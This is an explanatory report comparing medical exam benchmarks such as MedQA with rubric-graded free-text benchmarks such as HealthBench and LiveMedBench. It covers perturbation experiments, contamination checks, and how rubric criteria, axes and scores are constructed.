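# Medical AI benchmarks: factual accuracy against completeness, context awareness and community relevance

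## What medical question sets measure and what they leave out

Medical AI benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare how well language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, handle medical questions. The two main kinds are exam benchmarks and free-text benchmarks. An exam benchmark is a set of questions, usually multiple choice and often from medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match an answer key. In a free-text benchmark, the model writes an open answer, as it might to a patient, and a grader checks it against a list of requirements. The best models now get nearly everything right on the older exam benchmarks. They score lower on free-text benchmarks, where they tend to lose more points for answers that are incomplete or don't fit the person asking than for factual errors. Researchers have not settled how much of the difference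 in scores comes from the models, how much comes from the tests, and what it implies about how developers train the models.

### How an exam benchmark works

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected the questions of MedQA, one of the best-known exam benchmarks, from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, about a tenth of them set aside for testing. Each consists of a text, a list of options and one correct answer. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from every US question, which left four, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. (Versions with five options also circulate.)

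Few of these questions ask for a bare fact. In a sample of 100 from the US part, 98 described a patient and then asked for the likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test or something similar. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. The question covers his sexual history, diabetes, temperature and blood pressure, and the results of three urine tests. The options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, plus the autoimmune disease lupus, and the answer is chlamydia. Choosing it takes some reasoning, and a question about treatment takes more because the model has to work out the diagnosis first.

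Exam benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and no doctor has to mark the answers. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as low-cost tests of factual breadth and coverage across specialties, which seems about right. But even this simple marking can go wrong. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that an early marking script for *Medmarks*, their suite of 30 medical benchmarks, marked models wrong when they picked the right option but wrote it in an unexpected form.

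### How exam scores became the standard measure

When MedQA appeared, the best method that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the US test questions right. Scores rose quickly once large language models arrived. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM, more than 17 points above the previous best. Two months later, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, without any medical training, performed at or near the passing threshold on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). By May 2023, Google's successor to Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2, had reached 86.5% on MedQA, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023).

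Exam scores have become the usual evidence that a model knows medicine, probably in part because a pass mark is easy to understand. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare from 2022 to 2024. According to OpenEvidence's summary, *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions, and only 5% used data from real patients.

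By 2026, MedQA scores barely separated the best models. In April 2026, the testing company Vals AI ranked OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, and the ten best models were within 0.7 points of one another. Vals AI now says on its *MedQA* page that it has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. It also warns that the questions have been public since 2020, so models may have seen them in training.

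Memorised answers can't fully explain high scores, however. Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, ran several models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist training two days after the questions became public. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 199 of 200 right. A panel of 51 physicians who teach for the exam got 194, and candidates who volunteered their answer sheets averaged 131. The researchers concluded that such results are not evidence of autonomous clinical reasoning.

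Scores depend on which questions a tester picks and how the test is run. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool, announced a score of 100% on the USMLE, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. In a later *Nature Medicine* comparison, the tool scored 89.6% on US licensing questions and Google's Gemini scored 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. MedXpertQA is a harder exam set with 4,460 expert-level questions, and the best result on LLM Stats' *MedXpertQA* page is 78.4%. However, it still gives the model the same kinds of help as easier exams do.

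### What the format supplies

An invented question in the style of MedQA describes a 34-year-old woman who works in a nursing home and has had vomiting and watery diarrhoea since last night. Several residents have the same illness. She has no fever, blood in her stool or long-term illness, and she takes no medicines. The model must choose the most likely cause from norovirus, the parasite *Giardia*, coeliac disease and appendicitis. It gets full marks for choosing norovirus, the correct answer.

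Suppose someone types into a chatbot, "been throwing up and got the runs since last night, what is it?" and the model replies that it is probably norovirus. Even if that is correct, the answer is poor help for a sick person. It doesn't mention fluids or the signs that should send someone to a doctor, and it doesn't ask about the person's age or whether they have kidney disease.

An exam question already includes the patient's history. The question writer supplies the details that matter for the answer, such as a woman's work, stool and medicines, often with a few distractions, such as the fact that a man with chlamydia has a mother with rheumatoid arthritis. A model can't lose marks for failing to ask about something, because there is no patient to ask.

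*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) includes a test case in which a patient reveals symptoms over four messages. The patient first reports only vomiting and suspects food poisoning. They mention thirst and tiredness in the second message, a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection in the third, and odd breathing, belly pain and a plan to go to sleep in the fourth. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. An exam question about the same patient would list all of these details at the start. In the conversation, a model that answers "norovirus" to the first message and stops there has given a plausible answer, but it may have missed an emergency.

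The answer options also make questions easier. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* that a list of choices often reduces the task to telling the right option from the wrong ones, which is easier than coming up with the answer unaided. In a question about an outbreak in a nursing home, for example, a model that would not have produced "norovirus" on its own can select it from the list. It can also reach the answer by elimination, ruling out coeliac disease because it isn't contagious. When Lasik and colleagues rebuilt exam questions to remove some of these aids, the best model's score fell by roughly 30 points.

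The answer key checks only which option a model selects. In the Spanish study, the models also had to justify each answer in clinical terms, but their justifications didn't count towards the score. A model could pick norovirus, wrongly recommend antibiotics in its explanation and still get the mark. Whether the explanation would make sense to a frightened parent doesn't affect the score either. Each question also stands alone, whereas a doctor moves from symptoms to tests to treatment to follow-up, with each step depending on the one before. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* draws this contrast in its critique of scoring question by question.

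Exam scores are still useful, because a model that can't pick norovirus from a list of four options is unlikely to advise the patient well. But they test only one part of the job.

### Five qualities of an answer

Free-text benchmarks try to test the rest with a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one answer. Each criterion adds points for something wanted or subtracts points for an error, and a language model decides which criteria the answer meets. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a free-text benchmark with cases from online medical communities, includes an example that fits the sick nursing-home worker. One criterion rewards an answer for identifying norovirus as the likely cause, and another penalises it for suggesting antibiotics.

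Each rubric criterion belongs to an axis, the quality it measures. The widely used axes come from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists five: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The first four matter most in this report.

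*Accuracy* can mean the share of correct choices on an exam benchmark or, as an axis, whether an answer's statements are factually right. "Probably norovirus" does well on that axis. Advice to take antibiotics would do badly because, as CDC's *About Norovirus* explains, they fight bacteria and norovirus is a virus. In HealthBench, the axis also covers admitting uncertainty where the evidence is unclear, so a flat "you have norovirus" in reply to a one-line message could lose points even if it turned out to be true.

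*Completeness* is whether an answer contains everything the person needs to act safely. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of how doctors and automated graders judge completeness, defines an omission as missing information whose absence could harm the patient, for instance by delaying care. On the study's five-point scale, answers without emergency warning signs get the lowest score, and a technically accurate answer that doesn't tell the patient what to do if symptoms persist or get worse gets only a 3. For norovirus, the missing information is ordinary advice. The CDC recommends plenty of liquids, oral rehydration fluids for mild dehydration and medical care for severe dehydration. In children, it lists crying with few or no tears and unusual sleepiness or fussiness as signs to watch for.

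*Context awareness* is whether an answer fits the person and the place, and whether the model asks for missing facts. For example, children under five, older adults and people with weakened immune systems are more likely to become severely ill from norovirus, according to the Maryland Department of Health's *Norovirus Fact Sheet*, and Altru's *Norovirus infection* page adds people with other medical conditions to those at high risk of dehydration. Some patients with kidney disease have to limit how much they drink, so an answer that recommends "plenty of liquids" may be unsafe for them even if it is accurate and complete for the typical patient.

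*Communication quality* is whether the answer is clear, well ordered and suited to its reader. A model might include everything the patient needs but put the warning signs in the ninth paragraph, under the heading "hypovolaemia", where the patient may well not find or understand them.

The boundaries between these axes depend partly on how criteria are classified. In one worked example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a criterion that an emergency referral "must appear early and clearly" counts towards completeness, though it could just as well count towards communication. If a rubric assigns many such criteria to one axis, a model's score on that axis will depend on this classification as well as on the model.

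A fifth quality, *community relevance*, belongs to the test more than to any single answer. A test has it when the questions, and the standard for a good answer, reflect the language, customs, resources and health system of the people the model will serve. This is different from communication quality. An answer to the norovirus question may tell the reader, in plain English, to buy rehydration sachets at the pharmacy and ring an out-of-hours doctor. That advice is clear, but it is useless to a family with no pharmacy within a day's travel. If the rubric was written for a well-supplied city, the answer would still get full marks, and nobody could tell from the score that anything was wrong.

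HealthBench has a group of conversations on global health that test whether a model adapts its advice to local resources and diseases, but someone still has to decide what good advice in a given place looks like. Lasik and colleagues argue that benchmarks should start from local practice because medical questions call for local knowledge of disease patterns, health-system constraints, and social and cultural factors. A national exam reflects local practice to some extent, but it is based on what a country's examiners expect of its doctors, which may differ from what patients ask.

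### What the gap could mean

A 96% on MedQA and a much lower score on a rubric are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that models know medicine but can't use it. An open answer can lose points in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so some drop would appear even if the model were equally good at everything. Comparing the axes within one free-text benchmark is only somewhat fairer. Naming norovirus is probably an easier criterion to meet than mentioning every warning sign, and an automated grader can misjudge either. Part of the gap may therefore be real and part an effect of measurement, and the proportions matter to anyone relying on these scores.

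A test score can't show how a developer trained a model, and several kinds of training could leave a model weak on completeness and context. These weaknesses are commonly blamed on developers optimising models for factual correctness, which is plausible because an answer key makes a convenient training signal. Warner and colleagues, for example, offer MedQA and seven other datasets as ready-made environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and gets a reward for good answers.

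Flan-PaLM's record on MedQA was the first big exam result, but the same study gave reason not to read too much into such scores. Singhal and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the model's long answers to consumers' health questions. The clinicians found only 61.9% of them in line with scientific consensus and rated 29.7% as potentially harmful, so the free-text answers had factual problems as well as problems with completeness or tone. The team then lightly tuned the model using a few example answers. Agreement with consensus rose to 92.6% and potentially harmful answers fell to 5.8%, close to the 92.9% and 6.5% for clinicians' own answers. This pilot evaluation of a 2022 model can't settle whether the same is true of current models, but it suggests that a model may have much more medical knowledge than its untuned answers show. If so, a low free-text score is weak evidence that the knowledge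 is missing.

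## Experiments that alter exam questions

A model that scores 96% on MedQA may remember the answers from training, pick up cues from the options, or really know the medicine. If it knows the medicine, its trouble with free-text answers comes from things that exams never require, such as asking for a missing fact. All three explanations can be partly true of the same model. Researchers try to separate them by altering exam questions in ways that shouldn't trouble someone who knows the medicine and measuring how far scores fall, since the pattern should differ for each explanation.

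| Change to the question | If the model remembers the questions | If the options contain cues | If the model knows the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use questions written after its training | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the right option with "none of these" | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |
| Remove all the options | Little change | Score falls | Small fall |
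| Remove facts the answer depends on | Score stays above chance | Score stays above chance | Score falls to about chance |

### Changing the answer options

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. Six models answered the original and altered versions, reasoning step by step in writing.

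All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four fell much further. Llama-3.3-70B went from 80.9% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match familiar patterns more than they reason. A model that had worked out the answer should choose "none" when that answer isn't listed. But exams also reward picking the best available option, so part of the drop may come from models choosing a slightly wrong option over "none". The sample is also small. DeepSeek-R1's drop comes to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 19 points. The test also can't separate the effects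 of memory and cues, because removing the right option disrupts both.

Lasik and colleagues made the same change to thousands of Polish exam questions. They tested 21 models, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On the exam for medical graduates, the score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 88.3% to 52.8%. Llama-3.3-70B, which also took the MedQA test, lost 38 points there and 68 on the English version of the Polish exam. The two tests have different questions, but the lack of written reasoning probably explains a good part of the gap between the two drops.

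One model, the small medical model MediPhi, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version, which Lasik and colleagues traced to a bias towards the "none" option. On the English version, it fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model chooses "none", which has little to do with medicine.

Another of their alterations removes the answer options, which can help a model reach the right answer by elimination. One question lists three statements about the side effects of chemotherapy and offers five answers: "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". Someone who knows only that statement 3 is false can rule out three of the five. In the altered version, the model has to list the true statements itself. Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84.0% to 62.8% on graduate exam questions of this kind. Some of that drop occurs because a guess is less likely to succeed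 when the model must get the whole set exactly right, since three statements allow seven possible sets and the original question has only five options.

For some questions, Lasik and colleagues removed the options and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mark the answers. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63% on these, against 75% on the unaltered exams, though the two averages cover different questions. The marking was also somewhat generous. In a check on 743 answers from other models, the grader accepted 270 and medical experts accepted 220. Even so, a model that answers well over half of such questions correctly without options must know a fair amount of medicine.

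It isn't clear whether these drops have shrunk in newer models. Smaller drops are plausible, because the reasoning models lost least in the MedQA test and most leading models now reason in this way. But Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 model, still lost 35 points when it couldn't reason in writing. More reasoning may also not eliminate the drops. Warner and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved their scores on all but two Medmarks datasets, one of which tests whether models recognise when none of the options is right. To establish whether the drops have shrunk, researchers would need to test the strongest current models on the original and altered questions with reasoning switched on.

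Shuffling the answer options is a milder change, and the best models handle it fairly well. Warner and colleagues ran a set of 100 unusual medical questions several times with the options in different orders. The best and worst runs were 5 points apart for both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3 and 2 points respectively when the order stayed the same. For Grok 4, the gap was 11 points with shuffling and 2 without. Smaller models tended to be less robust across the suite.

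### Taking away needed facts

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin, without the images. It used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. A model that scored well above that without the images must have been relying on something else.

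GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also scored above 37% without the images. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer. Refusing is arguably right when the image is missing, but it counts as a wrong answer.

To see where the extra marks came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the images, GPT-5 then fell to 20%, which is no better than guessing. If it had remembered the right answer to each question, changing the wrong options shouldn't have mattered so much. The original options must have carried information, either because they contained cues, since exam writers choose wrong options to go with the right one, or because the full set reminded the model of a question it had seen. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Lasik and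 colleagues cite an earlier study by Balepur and colleagues that gave models the options without the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 points, and Balepur and colleagues concluded that memory alone couldn't explain this.

When the images were present, the same swap had the opposite effect, raising GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Much of the difficulty of these questions evidently comes from how plausible the wrong options are, so a test writer can move a score by more than 20 points without changing the patient's case.

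Some of the smaller effects are less convincing. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's score fell 5.7 points without images and rose 4.6 points with them. They treat the fall as a sign of shortcuts and the rise as probably chance, but each change amounts to about ten questions or fewer, so both could be chance.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The scores also count against the idea that the models rely on memory alone, because a model that only remembered the old answers would have kept giving them and scored close to zero.

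### Checking for memory

The most direct way to check whether a model relies on memorized questions is to test it on questions it can't have seen. GPT-5.2 scored 199 out of 200 on a two-day-old Spanish exam, which is strong evidence that a model can score high without having memorized the questions. However, models score lower on newer cases in LiveMedBench, a free-text benchmark.

One way Lasik and colleagues tested for memorization was to have six models pick out the original wording of an exam question from altered copies. A model that had seen the question should find this easier. They estimated that about 9% of the 2015 questions had leaked into Qwen3.5-35B's training data, along with about 10% of the 2026 questions, which it shouldn't have been able to see. Estimates for the other models weren't consistently lower for 2026 either, so much of what the quiz picks up may be noise.

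They also searched the web for 194 questions from the 2023 graduate exam. The search found 169 pages with the same question, and 36 with the correct answer as well. For the specialist exam, which doctors take after further training, it found no page with both. If memory of leaked answers explained the scores, altering the questions should lower scores more on the graduate exam. The two best models lost about the same on both exams, 31 to 32 points. Most of the weaker models lost more on the graduate exam. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, lost 49 points there and 40 on the specialist exam. But these models also started with higher scores on the graduate exam, so they had more points to lose. Memory may help some models, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the best ones do well.

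Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) developed MedEvalArena, a benchmark that testers can regenerate, and used it to compare six frontier models. New questions make it less likely that a model has memorized the answers, but if they are also multiple choice, their options can still contain cues.

### Changing the wording or the patient

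Real patients don't use the tidy clinical language of exam questions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite questions from cancer patients, posts from a Reddit medical forum and exam-style cases. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound unsure, with words such as "maybe" and "kind of", or added exclamations. The researchers left out conditions where gender matters medically. They also turned some of the cases into conversations and summaries.

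Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or other resource. Changes of gender and style shifted the models' advice more than the students'. The students were more affected when they read a case as an AI-written conversation or summary, perhaps because the rewriting hid or played down some details.

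This experiment has no answer key, so it measures whether advice is consistent, not whether it is right. The students often disagreed with one another. The models, which included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, are old. But the experiment does show a weakness that an exam score could hide, because exam questions are all written in the same style.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied a similar idea to 150 MedQA questions. They began each question with a line giving the patient's sex and describing the patient as White, Black or Hispanic, then compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed the fewest answers, at 16%.

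That figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. When a question didn't open with an age, the added line made the patient 45, even if the case was about a newborn. One question about the statistics of an HIV study began with "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", followed by text that had nothing to do with him. Some models may have changed their answers because the question no longer made sense.

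### What exams never require

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also tested a task that exams leave out. After answering a question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different option correct. In one question, a 50 kg patient needs 1,500 units of the blood thinner heparin. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose to 3,000 units. In a question about bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, but this did not change the correct answer.

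The models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts to make a small change to a question so that a different answer became correct. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the ordinary questions correctly but succeeded at 63.3% of these changes. This looks like a gap between knowing an answer and understanding why it is right, but the task had problems. The target was the first listed option that differed from the model's original answer, and there may have been no small change that could make it correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also judged most of the attempts, and no clinician checked its work.

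A study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, provides better evidence. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored the output at each stage against a medical manual. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant facts. But the models did consistently poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the conditions that might explain the first symptoms.

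Here the models and patients stay the same, and only the amount of information changes. A model that can name the disease only at the end has most or all of the knowledge it needs, but can't use it while the information is incomplete. Ordinary exam questions don't test this ability because they provide the information at the start.

### The case for keeping exams

Exam benchmarks still have advantages, most clearly their low cost. Warner and colleagues estimate that running gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort on all 19 automatically checkable benchmarks in Medmarks cost about $11 in computing time.

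Scoring against an answer key is less objective when the questions are flawed. A physician who reviewed samples from four of the benchmarks in Medmarks found many questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. One question about the right blade angle for a dental procedure has only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as options, with no angles. Reproducing a score also depends on using the same instructions. An older set of instructions for the Polish exams included the sample answer "Correct answer is B". Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% on the English version of the graduate exam with those instructions, and 78.5% with simpler instructions and output limited to valid answers, while the best model's score barely changed.

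One defence of exams is that they may rank models in much the same order as free-text tests do. If so, a cheap exam could replace an expensive rubric when someone only wants to know which model is better. Rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Across the 21 models in the Polish study, the rank correlation between average exam scores and average scores on questions without options is about 0.86. That is high, but the comparison favors a high correlation because the questions come from the same exams, the open answers are short, and the models range from very weak to fairly strong.

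Medmarks offers a harder test, with one set of automatically checkable tasks, most of them exam-style questions, and another of open-ended tasks, including HealthBench, that language models grade. Warner and colleagues don't report a correlation between scores on the two sets, but their results for the 12 models tested on both give a rank correlation of about 0.55. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the checkable tasks and eighth on the open-ended ones. Excluding that one model raises the correlation to about 0.71.

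Neither figure is a clean comparison of exams with free-text answers to patients, because the checkable set includes medical calculations and the open-ended set includes writing and correcting clinical notes. Most of the 12 models were also strong, which tends to lower a correlation because they differ less. Still, the results suggest that exams are good for telling weak models from strong ones but much less reliable for choosing among strong ones, which is the choice a hospital or developer usually faces. For example, Baichuan M3, a medical model built on Qwen3 235B, did about as well as Qwen3 on the checkable tasks but clearly better on the open-ended ones, so an exam score alone would not have shown the improvement.

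Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the answers are good enough. Suppose four models take an exam and then answer patients' questions, and a doctor measures how much of the necessary advice each one gives. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Model | Exam score | Necessary advice included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 45% |
| C | 80% | 38% |
| D | 70% | 30% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is exactly 1 and the best model can always be identified from its exam score. Yet model A leaves out half of what patients need to know. If every model included 40 points more of the advice, the correlation would still be 1, because it depends only on the order. The overall scores in Medmarks have the same limitation because they are win rates, which record how often a model beats the others on each dataset. They would look the same if every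 model left out half the warning signs.

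## How multi-axis rubrics are written and scored

To measure how much of the necessary advice a model gives, someone has to decide what a particular patient needs to hear and write it in a form a grader can check. Designers of free-text benchmarks usually choose cases, write yes-or-no criteria for each, give every criterion an axis and a number of points, have a grader compare the model's answer with the criteria, and combine the results into a score. Their choices at any of these steps can raise or lower a model's score even if its answers stay the same.

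### From general ratings to case-specific criteria

An older way to grade free text automatically is to count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues reject such measures because they fail to capture clinical correctness. For example, "you don't need antibiotics" would score well against the reference answer "you need antibiotics" because the two share most of their words.

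In the Flan-PaLM study (*Nature*, 2023), Singhal and colleagues had clinicians rate the answers on several scales, including one for missing content. The idea that a correct answer can be incomplete is therefore older than the current rubrics. But the scales were the same for every question, so raters had to decide for themselves what a good answer to each one would contain, and two raters could reasonably expect different things. Researchers also needed a new round of ratings for every new model.

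Holistic judging saves clinicians' time by asking a language model for one overall score, but the standard is even harder to inspect because nobody has written down what the judge should look for. With a case-specific rubric, physicians make the medical judgement before grading begins. For example, they decide that an answer about norovirus should recommend fluids, and the grader only has to check whether it does.

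### How physicians wrote HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and most later medical rubrics draw on it. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a health professional, and the model must write the reply.

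Most of the conversations are synthetic, and Liu and Liu warn that they may therefore lack the odd phrasing, changes of topic and unexpected worries of real patients. About 85% are in English. A quarter contain 18 words or fewer, and only about a fifth mention the patient's age, so they leave a model much more to ask about than a MedQA question does.

Each HealthBench conversation has one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, which documents a UK government version of the test, lists how many conversations each theme has.

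| Theme | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 |
| Communication suited to the user's expertise | 919 |
| Context-seeking (asking for missing facts) | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | 482 |
| Health data tasks, such as summarising notes | 477 |
| Response depth | 360 |

The theme describes the whole conversation and the axis a single criterion. For example, a conversation about an emergency can have criteria for accuracy, completeness and communication quality.

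The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, prints some of the criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gains 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more phone calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse.

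The first of these criteria is hard to dispute. The second looks more like one physician's favourite tip, since a model could give excellent advice on posture without mentioning phone calls. The third deducts points for an omission, so a model can lose points even if everything it says is true.

Some rubrics count the same omission twice. Ravichandran and colleagues give four criteria for a case in which a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. An answer gets 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also gets 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The medical assistant they tested mentioned fluids but didn't tell the user to call for help or specify a dose, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. It would have scored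 17 if it had added one sentence at the start about calling for help.

Completeness is the most common axis in HealthBench. According to Inspect Evals, it accounts for 39% of criteria, followed by accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on these figures. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, all with patients or other lay users, and kept the original axis labels. Its counts work out at 43% completeness, 29% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 7% communication quality and 4% instruction following, which is a close match for such a small sample.

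### How LiveMedBench automates the work

Writing tens of thousands of criteria takes a lot of physicians' time, and the questions start to go out of date once OpenAI publishes them. For LiveMedBench, released in February 2026, Yan and colleagues used language models to do most of this work. They collect new cases every week from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. They include a discussion only if a verified physician has replied to it, and they exclude anything that was posted before 2023 or depends on an image, audio or video.

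Three AI agents then turn each discussion into a test case.

1. The *Screener* extracts the facts about the patient, the main question and the physician's advice.
2. The *Validator* checks that the question is a meaningful medical one and lists the facts needed to answer it. It drops the case unless the discussion supplies more than half of them. It also compares the advice with guidelines and published research, and drops the case if they contradict any part of it.
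3. The *Controller* compares the extracted facts with the original discussion and rejects the case if an earlier agent made something up. Otherwise, it writes the final case description and reference answer.

The rule about missing facts excludes questions that nobody could answer, but it probably also removes many cases where the best reply would be to ask for more information. Only 4.5% of LiveMedBench cases have context-seeking as their theme, compared with about 12% of HealthBench conversations.

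A small language model with 4 billion parameters then writes the rubric. It keeps only the advice that fits the theme of the case, so it drops diet tips from an emergency case. It turns each piece of advice into a yes-or-no question, adds questions about possible errors, and assigns each question an axis and points. This produces 16,702 criteria for 2,756 cases, or about six per case, compared with about ten in HealthBench.

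Two physicians reviewed 292 of these criteria and accepted 96% and 91% of them as correct and relevant. These rates suggest that the individual criteria are sound, but they don't show what the rubrics leave out. If the physician in the original discussion forgot to mention the warning signs of dehydration, the rubric is unlikely to include them, so a model that lists them would probably earn no points for doing so. The point values also may not reliably reflect medical importance. The instructions reserve 10 points for life-threatening issues, yet the example that follows gives 10 points for naming norovirus.

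For LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues kept five of HealthBench's seven themes, dropping health data tasks and global health because online communities have fewer such cases. Without global health, HealthBench's largest theme, LiveMedBench barely tests community relevance. They also replaced the instruction-following axis with one for safety, which covers dangerous treatments and missing warnings. This makes scores on the other axes harder to compare across the two benchmarks, because a missing warning might count against completeness in HealthBench but against safety in LiveMedBench.

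The mix of criteria is different too.

| Axis | HealthBench | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 51.2% |
| Completeness | 39% | 24.7% |
| Context awareness | 16% | 7.8% |
| Communication quality | 8% | 9.4% |
| Instruction following | 4% | None |
| Safety | None | 6.9% |

Suppose a model meets 80% of accuracy criteria and 50% of all others. Ignoring points and penalties, it would meet about 60% of the criteria with HealthBench's mix and 65% with LiveMedBench's. The difference of 5 points would come entirely from what the designers chose to ask. (Real scores on LiveMedBench tend to be lower than on HealthBench, so other differences between them evidently matter more.)

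### Turning criteria into a score

Both benchmarks use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the automated grader. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the error. The score for one answer is then:

**score = total points of the criteria met ÷ total of all positive points**

An invented rubric for the sick nursing-home worker shows how this works.

| Criterion | Axis | Points |
|---|---|---|
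| Names norovirus as the likely cause | Accuracy | +10 |
| Recommends fluids | Completeness | +5 |
| Lists warning signs | Completeness | +7 |
| Asks about age and kidney disease | Context awareness | +6 |
| Uses plain language | Communication quality | +2 |
| Advises antibiotics | Accuracy | −8 |

The positive points add up to 30. An answer that names norovirus in plain language, and does nothing else on the list, scores 12/30, or 0.40. If it also advises antibiotics, its score drops to 4/30, or 0.13, although an exam would give both answers full marks.

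| Answer | Exam mark | Points | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names norovirus in plain language | 1 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Does the same but advises antibiotics | 1 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Meets every positive criterion except naming norovirus | 0 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Meets every positive criterion but advises antibiotics | 1 | 22 | 0.73 |

The answer without a diagnosis scores much higher than the short correct one. That seems right for this patient, who needs fluids and a list of warning signs more than the name of a virus. The same result would be strange for a patient whose treatment depends on the diagnosis, and the physicians writing that rubric would have to give the diagnosis many more points.

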